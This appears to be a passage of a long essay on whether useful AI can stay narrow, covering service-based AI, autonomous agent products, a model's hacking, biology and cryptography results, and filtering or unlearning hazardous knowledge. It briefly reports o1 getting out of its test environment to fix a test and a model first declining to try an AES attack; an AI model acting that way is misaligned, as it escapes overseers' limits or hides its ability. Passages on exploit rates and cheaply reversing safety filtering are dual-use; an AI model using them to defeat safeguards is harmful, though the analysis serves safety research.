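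A company looking for a drug could use one service to propose molecules, another to predict side effects and a third to plan the trials. If it also needed to model an unusual disease, a development service would build a tool for that. People would choose between the options at each stage. Agents would be one kind of product among others, and nobody would need one to make progress.

Drexler claims that this arrangement lets services compete and check each other's work. He also claims that a service can know a great deal about the world while having a tightly limited task, so it can still benefit from transfer. And he sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines. That last claim is a partial answer to Amdahl's law, because people can keep the few large decisions with little delay if they delegate the many small ones. A board that spends a week deciding which disease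 to work on delays a five-year project by less than half a percent, whereas requiring people to approve each of a million calculations would make the project impossible.

The main difficulty is coordination. Someone has to decide which services to call, pass the right information between them and notice when one service uses another's output incorrectly. If people do this, they become the bottleneck again, but an AI system would need a broad understanding of the project and the authority to direct everything else. It would then look much like the general agent that CAIS was supposed to replace. As Carlsmith points out, well-coordinated specialists might behave like a single agent, and Drexler lists the conditions for avoiding this as a matter for further study.

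CAIS may also provide less safety if general training produces the best specialists. Developers would then build the services by giving different instructions to copies of one general-purpose model. They would restrict what each copy does, but each would still have all the model's abilities. This would preserve some of the checks but lose the safety of using systems that lack dangerous skills.

Drexler acknowledges in his report that the services in CAIS could empower bad actors and make dangerous AGI agents easier to build, and that CAIS mitigates the problem of controlling AGI but does not solve it.

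### Agents in 2026

For several years after 2020, both sides of the tool AI argument looked partly wrong. Language models were far broader than Google Maps, but they mostly answered questions. Developers got a great deal of general ability from systems that hardly acted, which is roughly what Karnofsky had thought possible.

Then the companies started selling agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, says this is because agents make business sense and users want them. It adds that AI systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and cites o1, an OpenAI model that got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The website campaigns against superintelligence, and a single incident is weak evidence of a trend, but the commercial explanation fits what happened next.

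Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for customers paying $100 a month and opened it on 2 December to those paying $20. Dots browses the web, sends emails and makes purchases through accounts the user connects, without waiting for a request. Meta and the startup Instinct sell similar assistants. OpenAI has also switched Dots on by default for its large corporate customers.

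This shows that companies expect large demand for autonomy, but it doesn't yet show that customers will pay what it costs. In November the head of ChatGPT's consumer business called Dots "compute-heavy" and said offering it widely would take a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI says it has since made that breakthrough. It also expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, according to a report that Forlini cites, so its prices are weak evidence of what the service is worth.

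Users still keep some control. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, describes a payment feature that completes a purchase only with the user's approval. Requiring approval makes sense here because purchases are few, expensive and easy to judge, and approving one on a phone takes a second. Some people want more control than the products give them. Lassiter and Bent describe research in which users hesitated to give an agent instructions because they weren't sure how far it would go.

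The best figures on unsupervised work come from OpenAI itself. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's researchers were running 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. They could hardly have done so if each agent had needed constant attention.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the agents complete tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

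Agents succeeded at 35% of the longer tasks, which is more than task length alone would predict. If they made fatal mistakes at a steady rate per hour, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, and 46% would become about 21%. The difference suggests that the kind of task matters a good deal as well as the length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

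These are a company's estimates about its own products, and they cover tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, not a random sample of research. They do show that autonomy is already worth having even when it fails more often than it works. A researcher who hands over ten jobs in the evening and finds four done in the morning has gained a lot, as long as the failures are easy to spot. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that OpenAI still says humans are central to its research, and puts the agent bills of the company's heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day. The company would presumably not pay that much if agents were only a convenience.

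So far, Gwern and Yudkowsky have been right about the direction of the market. Drexler has been right that people keep making the larger decisions, though this may be as much because the agents fail as because people lack an incentive to delegate those decisions.

### Where less is enough

Much valuable AI doesn't need to be general or autonomous. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. It doesn't decide which protein to study or what to do with the answer, and biologists would gain little if it did. Predicting protein structures suits a specialized system because the task has a fixed form, people need it done millions of times, and the answers are useful to many projects.

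Everyday chatbot requests are varied but rarely difficult. People ask for facts, summaries and ideas, and the best available model is often no better at these than a much cheaper one.

On harder tasks, a low price can make up for some lack of skill if a program can check the answers. Suppose a cheap model costs a fiftieth as much per attempt as the best one, so a customer can make fifty attempts for the price of one. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be more than 99%. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Fifty attempts are also no help if a person has to read them all.

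Even agents don't always need the strongest model. Booking a class or ordering groceries takes breadth and some autonomy, but not exceptional skill. In November, OpenAI began sending different Dots tasks to different models, most of them less demanding than GPT-6 Astra, its top model at the time. By OpenAI's measure, its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as Astra on the harder everyday tasks.

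GPT-6.2 Sol is evidence that people can run errands without the most expensive model, but it is still a general-purpose model, so it isn't evidence that they can do without generality. AlphaFold is better evidence that they can, but only for tasks like predicting protein structures.

### Work that needs both

| Kind of work | Breadth | Autonomy | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein structures | Little | Little | Very high, in one field |
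| Driving a taxi | Little | High | High, in one field |
| Answering everyday questions | High | Little | Moderate |
| Running errands online | High | Moderate, with approval for purchases | Moderate |
| Long research and engineering projects | High | High | Very high, in several fields |

To be useful, an AI needs frontier generality when a job is difficult, combines several fields in a way nobody could have predicted, and comes up too rarely to justify building a specialized system. If the job were easier, a cheap general model would do. The AI needs autonomy when the work has too many steps, or has to happen too fast, for a person to approve each step.

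Long research projects meet all of these conditions. Each result changes what to do next, so nobody can write out the steps in advance and assign them to specialists. An experiment might fail because of the theory, the statistics or a software bug, and whoever investigates has to be able to consider all three. If the agent stopped for approval after every experiment, the project could go only as fast as the person approving it. Large software projects are much the same. So is defending a big computer network against automated attacks, where the defender has to understand many different systems and may have only hours to repair them.

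People can still set the aims of such work and judge its results, as they do at OpenAI. They can also divide some of it into services, as Drexler recommends, though this takes more coordination. Whether society could do without the rest is a separate question. But a developer who limits a system's breadth and autonomy makes it only slightly less useful for protein prediction or everyday questions, and much less useful for research and engineering. That includes AI research, where the companies that would have to accept the limits are among the heaviest users of agents.

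## Whether dangerous skills come with general skill

A developer who wants to keep an AI's breadth and autonomy might hope to give up only its dangerous skills. That works if those skills can lag behind the others. The best evidence comes from computer security, where researchers can measure the useful skill and the dangerous one on the same software.

### One flaw, two uses

OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, contained a serious flaw for 27 years. When OpenBSD sends data to another computer, it numbers the bytes and keeps a list of gaps, which are ranges the other computer hasn't confirmed receiving. The other computer reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but it didn't check the start. An attacker could report a start about two billion places from where it should be. The arithmetic then overflows, and OpenBSD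 passes two tests that should never both succeed. It deletes the only gap on its list, tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashes.

Anyone who understands this flaw knows roughly how to repair OpenBSD, by checking the start as well, and how to crash it, by sending a bad start. Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model from the AI company Anthropic, found the flaw in 2026 (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*).

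Once they have found a flaw, attackers and defenders do different work. A defender has to write a patch that doesn't break anything else. An attacker who wants to do more than cause a crash has to write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the computer, and this is often much harder than finding the flaw. But writing exploits also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and shows which flaws to fix first.

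In Anthropic's models, skill at attacking software lagged behind skill at defending it, but caught up within one generation. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Given flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181 working exploits.

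### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners, largely because of the model's hacking skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model solved each of 35 puzzles from hacking competitions in all ten attempts. The model also reproduced 83% of 1,507 known flaws in real software from a short description of each, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6.

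Almost all of the 181 Firefox exploits relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defences. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. It could exploit four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, and only unreliably.

The model also reduced the need for expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to work overnight on finding a way to take over a computer remotely, and they had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

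Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company did not explicitly train the model to do any of this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching. If they are right, a developer who is trying to make a model good at programming can also make it dangerously good at hacking.

Anthropic's explanation of how the skill arose is plausible, but it doesn't show that a model good at programming must also be a dangerous hacker. Anthropic trained the model partly on public text from the internet, which includes a great deal about hacking, and a model can learn from such text without anyone intending it. To find out how much the text about hacking contributed, Anthropic would have to train a similar model without it and compare the two.

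### Testing the claims

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview separately and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model completed 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could complete any of these puzzles before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

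The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

A month later, a newer version of the same model took over the network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the first version had failed, in three of ten. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives both figures.

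A gradual general improvement can produce a jump in hacking success because small gains at each step compound. Suppose that all 32 steps have to go right, and that each has the same independent chance q of going right. The chance of finishing is then q³². Finishing three times in ten requires q to be about 96.3%, and finishing six times in ten requires about 98.4%. Raising q by about two percentage points therefore doubles the success rate, and making fewer careless mistakes of any kind could raise it that much. These numbers only illustrate the effect, because ten attempts are too few to estimate the rates precisely and a real agent can often recover from a failed step.

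AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long an expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It compares this with a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, implied by results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Similar rates are what we would expect if hacking depended mostly on general software skill, though two skills can also improve at the same rate for separate reasons. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the same spring, then considerably exceeded the hacking trend.

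Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combining about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding, because some of the tests that made the two models look equal had used an early version of Mythos Preview.

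Epoch AI is less sure about Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

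So the skill defenders and attackers share was already common before April, and the leap was mainly in the skill attackers need most. Later tests support this. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 898 flaws in widely used software. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and Opus 4.6 for 15.

### Biology and cryptography

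Computer security might be a special case, because hacking is close to programming and AI companies train their models heavily on programming. Biology is further from programming, so it provides another test of whether dangerous skills come with general skill.

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and reported an experiment with adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to carry genes into a patient's cells. Each model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. The correct answers came from a gene therapy company's unpublished work, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Anthropic also tested protein language models, which are specialised systems that learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Anthropic's general models did better, although it had not explicitly trained them for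 the task.

The same ability could help someone design a better gene therapy or a more dangerous virus. Because of the second possibility, Anthropic routed most biology and chemistry questions away from the version it sold to the public. But shell assembly is the easiest trait of this virus to predict. Going from a prediction to a design would also take much more work, as would going from a design to a pathogen that spreads. Still, the experiment undermines the idea that advanced biological skill will stay in specialised tools, where a developer of general models could ignore it.

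Even if the specialised skill stayed in separate programs, a general model could supply much of the expertise needed to use them. In another study, Mythos 5 worked on 14 protein targets, choosing where a drug should bind, picking and running the design programs, and recovering when they failed. Anthropic says it did as well as skilled people or better, and found strong drug candidates for nine of the targets.

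Mathematical skill can also be dangerous, because encryption relies on calculations that nobody knows how to do quickly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 worth of computing, and the person guiding it wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest keys, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations, a factor of about 67 million. No harm resulted, because HAWK was only a candidate standard, and reviews are meant to find such weaknesses early.

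A second project improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, one of the most widely used ciphers. At first the model made no serious attempt and responded that the existing attacks couldn't be improved. After the researcher told it, in effect, to be more ambitious, it found a method 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far too slow to use. Anyone who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the model lacked the skill, which is a reason to be cautious about inability arguments.

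On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. The weaknesses are unrelated to four papers Anthropic had published days earlier, which caused much alarm. Those papers concern newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers, and Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that they pose no immediate threat either.

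Finding a flaw helps defenders less here than it does with ordinary software, because maintainers can patch a program in days, but replacing a mathematical method means changing every system that uses it. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own replacement from several years away to the first half of 2027. An attacker who learned of a practical weakness could exploit it in the meantime.

The cryptography results suggest that a developer who wants a model to be very good at mathematics will have trouble keeping it unskilled at cryptography, since much of cryptanalysis is mathematics. But the results don't establish where the skill came from. The companies haven't described how they trained the unreleased models, and in the July projects researchers deliberately had the model work on ciphers.

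### What benchmark scores have in common

These cases come from a few models in a few fields. A broader approach is to run many models on many tests and check whether the same models do well on all of them.

The usual method is principal component analysis. Put the models in rows and the benchmarks in columns, and rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Then find the weighted total of the columns that varies most from model to model. This total is the first principal component, and it serves as a general ability score. With n benchmarks the total variance is n, so if the first component has variance λ, it accounts for a share λ/n of the differences between models. When every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r,

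λ/n = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For five unrelated benchmarks the share is 20%. If r is 0.875, it is 90%.

The second figure is close to what researchers find. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) examines 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding, and finds that one component accounts for 90% of the variance in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies a related method to 156 models and ten benchmarks, and finds that one factor accounts for 75%.

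How closely AI skills appear to be linked depends partly on which tests and models a researcher includes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.56 in one study and 0.73 in another. One study distinguished language modelling, reasoning and comprehension, but models that did well on comprehension tended to do well on the other two. Researchers can't settle how closely skills are linked with an index that gives each model a single score, because building one requires assuming a common scale. Anthropic uses such an index and warns that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change how strong Mythos Preview looks.

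Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, computed a general ability score from ordinary benchmarks and correlated it with scores on safety tests. They worried that developers would present general progress as progress in safety. The worry is reversed for tests of hazardous knowledge, where a model scores as safer if it knows less. A strong negative correlation between general ability and scores on these tests would mean that models become more dangerous as they improve.

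More recently, *FUSE* (2026) covered 12 commercial models from four families, released over 41 months. It separately measured each model's knowledge of chemical and biological weapons, how well the system resists harmful requests, and how harmful its answers are when it complies. Knowledge rose within every family, but resistance did not follow the same pattern and differed between families. So no family became more capable without also gaining knowledge of these weapons, though some companies were better than others at preventing their models from sharing it.

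The dangerous knowledge might still be separable from the rest, despite the correlation. Bakeries and burglaries both increase with a town's population, but a town can reduce burglary without losing its bakeries. Similarly, nearly all of these models' abilities have grown together because companies have trained most of the models by similar methods on similar text, with more computing power each year. The correlation describes only the models that companies chose to build, and few if any companies were trying to build one that knew everything except virology.

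Skills can differ even when they share a strong common factor. If two skills have a correlation of 0.875, predicting one from the other leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.875²), or about 48% of the standard deviation across models. In the invented example of the office assistant, a lag of 1.7 points out of 10 was enough to create a safe window. A difference of that size might well occur by chance, but a developer has to produce it deliberately, in the right skill, and maintain it as the model improves.

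A low correlation doesn't prove that two skills are separable either. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between one coding test and one test of difficult general knowledge, but some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models. To learn whether two skills can be separated, researchers have to deliberately change one and see what happens to the other.

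### Uneven skill

AI skill is still uneven, which is one reason to expect dangerous skills to be somewhat separate from general skill. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one recent model had gotten wrong. One task was to count the coffee mugs in a picture that had no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

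The researchers then tested for consistency. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and a model passes a group only if it answers each variant correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. By this standard, the same five models averaged 86%.

Consistency is so much harder because one wrong answer makes the whole group fail. Suppose a model answers one question six times and gets it right five times. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six answers, and only five of those groups leave out the wrong answer. The model's accuracy is 83%, but its score for getting four out of four right is 33%.

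The models' mistakes also cluster. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time, but the researchers found 86%. The models must be almost perfectly reliable on most groups and much worse on a few. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with it than with text.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. In the researchers' check, individual people got 91% of the original questions right. But a person who can do advanced mathematics can usually count mugs, so the models' pattern of failures is still strange by human standards.

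This unevenness offers little reassurance about safety, because developers didn't choose where their models are weak and would like them to see better. Being bad at counting objects also does little to stop a model from writing an exploit, which it can do entirely in text.

### Dangerous before dependable

Whether an AI system's inconsistency makes it a poor weapon depends on how many attempts the user gets.

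Like the buyer of a cheap model, an attacker can benefit from retrying many times. With 50 independent tries and a 10% chance on each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. Suppose an employer gives an AI a 50-step job and it gets each step right 99% of the time. If every step has to go right, the chance of finishing is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. The employer's AI is far more accurate on each step than the attacker's is on each try, but it is less likely to succeed overall. To finish the job 99% of the time, the employer's AI could make only about one mistake in 5,000 steps.

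The difference remains when both people have the same system and the same kind of task. In this table the task has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it.

| Chance of getting each step right | Success on one try | At least one success in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 95% | 7.7% | 98% |
| 99% | 60.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 99.9% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Nobody would use a system that is 95% reliable per step for a job that had to be done properly the first time, but it would be excellent for someone who needed only one success and could tolerate failures.

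Anthropic found the OpenBSD flaw by running the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. The search could succeed even if most runs failed.

Cheng and colleagues point out that a real attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, so exploit traders value dependable ones. But an attacker can often install a copy of the target's software and practise on it in private. In biology, each failed experiment uses up time and materials, so retrying helps less.

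Real attempts are also less independent than this arithmetic assumes, as the clustered mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest. If a system could always break into one company in ten and never into the others, 50 attempts on one of the others would all fail. But an attacker who tried 50 companies chosen at random would still get into at least one 99.5% of the time. Clustering therefore protects a particular target from a determined attacker much more than it protects everyone from a criminal who will rob any company.

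Defenders can retry too, and searching for flaws works as well for them as for attackers. But defenders also have to fix every flaw that matters, since an attacker may need only one, and fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched.

An AI can therefore cross the safe window's limit on hazard before it reaches the minimum for usefulness. This can happen when the harmful task tolerates failure and the useful one doesn't, even if the developer hoped the dangerous skill would lag behind. Usefulness can also come first, for example when researchers can discard an agent's failed jobs but a terrorist has only enough material for one attempt.

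## Removing dangerous knowledge from a general model

Correlations between test scores can't show whether a developer could remove virology from a model and leave everything else intact, but researchers have tried to do this in two ways. Data filtering removes hazardous text from the training data. Machine unlearning changes a trained model until it no longer shows the hazardous knowledge.

### How the two methods work

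A language model learns by predicting text. Its developers feed it tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct next token more probable. Its loss measures the error that remains in its predictions. A model trained on many virology papers will have a low loss on new ones.

To filter the data, a developer first collects examples of hazardous text. The developer then builds a classifier, a program that scores each document by its resemblance to the examples, and runs it over the whole training set. The developer removes every document that scores above a cut-off and trains the model on the rest as usual. Lowering the cut-off removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text.

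Unlearning needs some text to forget and some to retain. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the correct next token of the forget text less probable. This tends to damage the whole model, so developers usually combine it with normal training on the retain text. Another common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal signals towards a random pattern when the input is forget text and holds them steady when it is retain text.

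The usual test of removal is a set of multiple-choice questions called WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%. If removal works, the model's WMDP score falls to about 25% and its score on MMLU, a test of 57 academic subjects, stays the same.

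### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough public test of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the filtering.

The filter had two stages. First, a simple text search checked each document for telltale terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group that led the project. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 90% of the total, stayed in the training set. The rest went to a classifier meant to keep harmless documents that happened to use the terms. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

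The researchers compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged. This removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a short final stage that used more specialised text. The weak filter was the same in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it discarded only 5%.

The researchers also had to fix the WMDP biology test, because a model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest answer. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that hides the options and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

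With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they did much worse than the unfiltered model but slightly better than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the processing of harmful text. The filter had no noticeable effect on scores in the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from the removed material, or on tests of common sense and reading.

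Filtering's main advantage was durability. The researchers trained the models further on text about hazardous biology to see how fast they learned it. Earlier safeguards added after training had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the methods applied after training. When the researchers trained the models on unrelated text, as a company might do to adapt a model to its business, circuit breaking also wore off quickly, but filtering did not.

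The 300 million tokens are still less than 0.1% of what the models had already trained on, and Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap, but they think good training text is harder to get, since WMDP and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This difficulty could well stop an amateur, but a state weapons programme would already have the material.

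All of this concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. If a company keeps the parameters on its own servers, outsiders can retrain the model only as far as the company allows, so even a modest filter may remain effective.

### What unlearning achieves

On the standard tests, unlearning looks excellent. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports a method that lowers a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score slips from 58.9% to 58.1%. Measured from the 25% that guessing would get, the model loses 92% of its advantage on the hazardous questions and under 3% on the general ones. (Strictly speaking, this method redirects the model's signals as it runs and leaves the parameters alone.)

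Other methods do more damage to general ability. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), gradient ascent brought scores on hazardous knowledge close to chance but also lowered MMLU scores substantially. The paper's own method preserved more general ability, though it still lowered MMLU scores on the larger models. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) also reports near-chance scores on hazardous knowledge, with less damage than the aggressive methods.

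But a score near 25% may mean that the model has lost the knowledge or only that it has stopped showing it. Someone who has given up speaking French and someone who never learned it will both fail an oral exam, but with lessons the first will pass much sooner. Relearning speed is therefore the better test, and unlearning does badly on it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, concludes that unlearning can make models safer but sacrifices some good uses, and that even the versions designed to resist relearning last only several hundred training steps.

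### Newer methods

Most later experiments use much smaller models, which contain too little knowledge about weapons for anyone to measure a loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field. It filtered individual tokens, so the filter could remove one sentence about a disease from a news story and keep the rest.

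The effect grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. For filtering whole documents, the fraction was about a thirtieth. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend up to 5 billion parameters. It suggests that small models mostly learn how language works in general, which they can pick up from any text, while large ones also learn things that only the specialised text contains.

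Rathi and Radford found that a model trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions about twice as reliably as an unfiltered one, probably because unfamiliar text is easy to recognise. This counts against the worry that a model without dangerous knowledge couldn't learn to refuse dangerous questions because it wouldn't recognise them. A model trained with document filtering did worse, and often refused harmless questions too.

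Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning in *DETER*. They filtered out medical documents, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of those documents after every 50 steps of normal training. The table gives their results for models of about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much higher the loss on exam questions was than for an unfiltered model, so a developer wants a high number for medicine and low numbers for other subjects.

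| Method | General subjects | Biology | Medicine | Tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

RMU reduced medical performance the most, but its effect lasted hardly longer than that of the token filtering it was added to. DETER's effect lasted 20 times as long, though the 2.09 million tokens needed to undo it are only about 0.01% of the text the model trained on. These results count medical knowledge as relearned when the model predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does. On medical exam questions, DETER's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest test.

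A different approach lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines it to a part that developers can remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) set aside some of a small model's parameters for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only those parameters, and the researchers set them to zero at the end. This slowed training on everything else by 6%. The resulting model resisted relearning seven times as long as a model treated with RMU, and about as long as one trained on filtered data. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to models made up of many components called experts, by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that developers can remove.

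Roland and colleagues used separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Switching modules on and off gives models with different knowledge, so one training run replaced five. The method also worked better than filtering the training data when labels were missing. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, filtering hardly worked. The filtered model did as well on the forbidden subjects as a normal model given 85% of the training. With removable modules, the figure was 60%. Once a module has begun to specialise in virology, unlabelled virology text seems to change mostly that module.

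### Use in real models

Companies say little about how they filter training data. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the data for its 2025 open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who conceived the *Deep Ignorance* project, told the magazine that the big companies could certainly do this kind of work but are "incredibly secretive" about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that no developer had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how well the removal worked.

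In an experiment published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The model's advantage over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by a third and its useful abilities survived, but it was still far from ignorant.

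Developers don't filter weapons knowledge out of every new model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content but leaves filters for specific harms to future work. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released for general use in September, is the same underlying model as the less restricted Mythos 5.1, so its extra safeguards block access to dangerous knowledge without removing it.

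The makers of specialised biology models have gone further. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. The developers of the protein model ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. To test how well this works, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins.

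As the models grew, the filtered ones improved at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins almost exactly as much as the unfiltered ones did. For viral proteins, they improved only 36% as much. But most of the damage was to predictions about one family, the retroviruses, and the filter made almost no difference for some other families. Relearning cost at most about $80 in computing, even for the largest model.

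### Looking it up and working it out

A model that was never taught something may still be able to use that information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The models trained on filtered data did well. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstract, although none of the defences withstood every combination of attacks.

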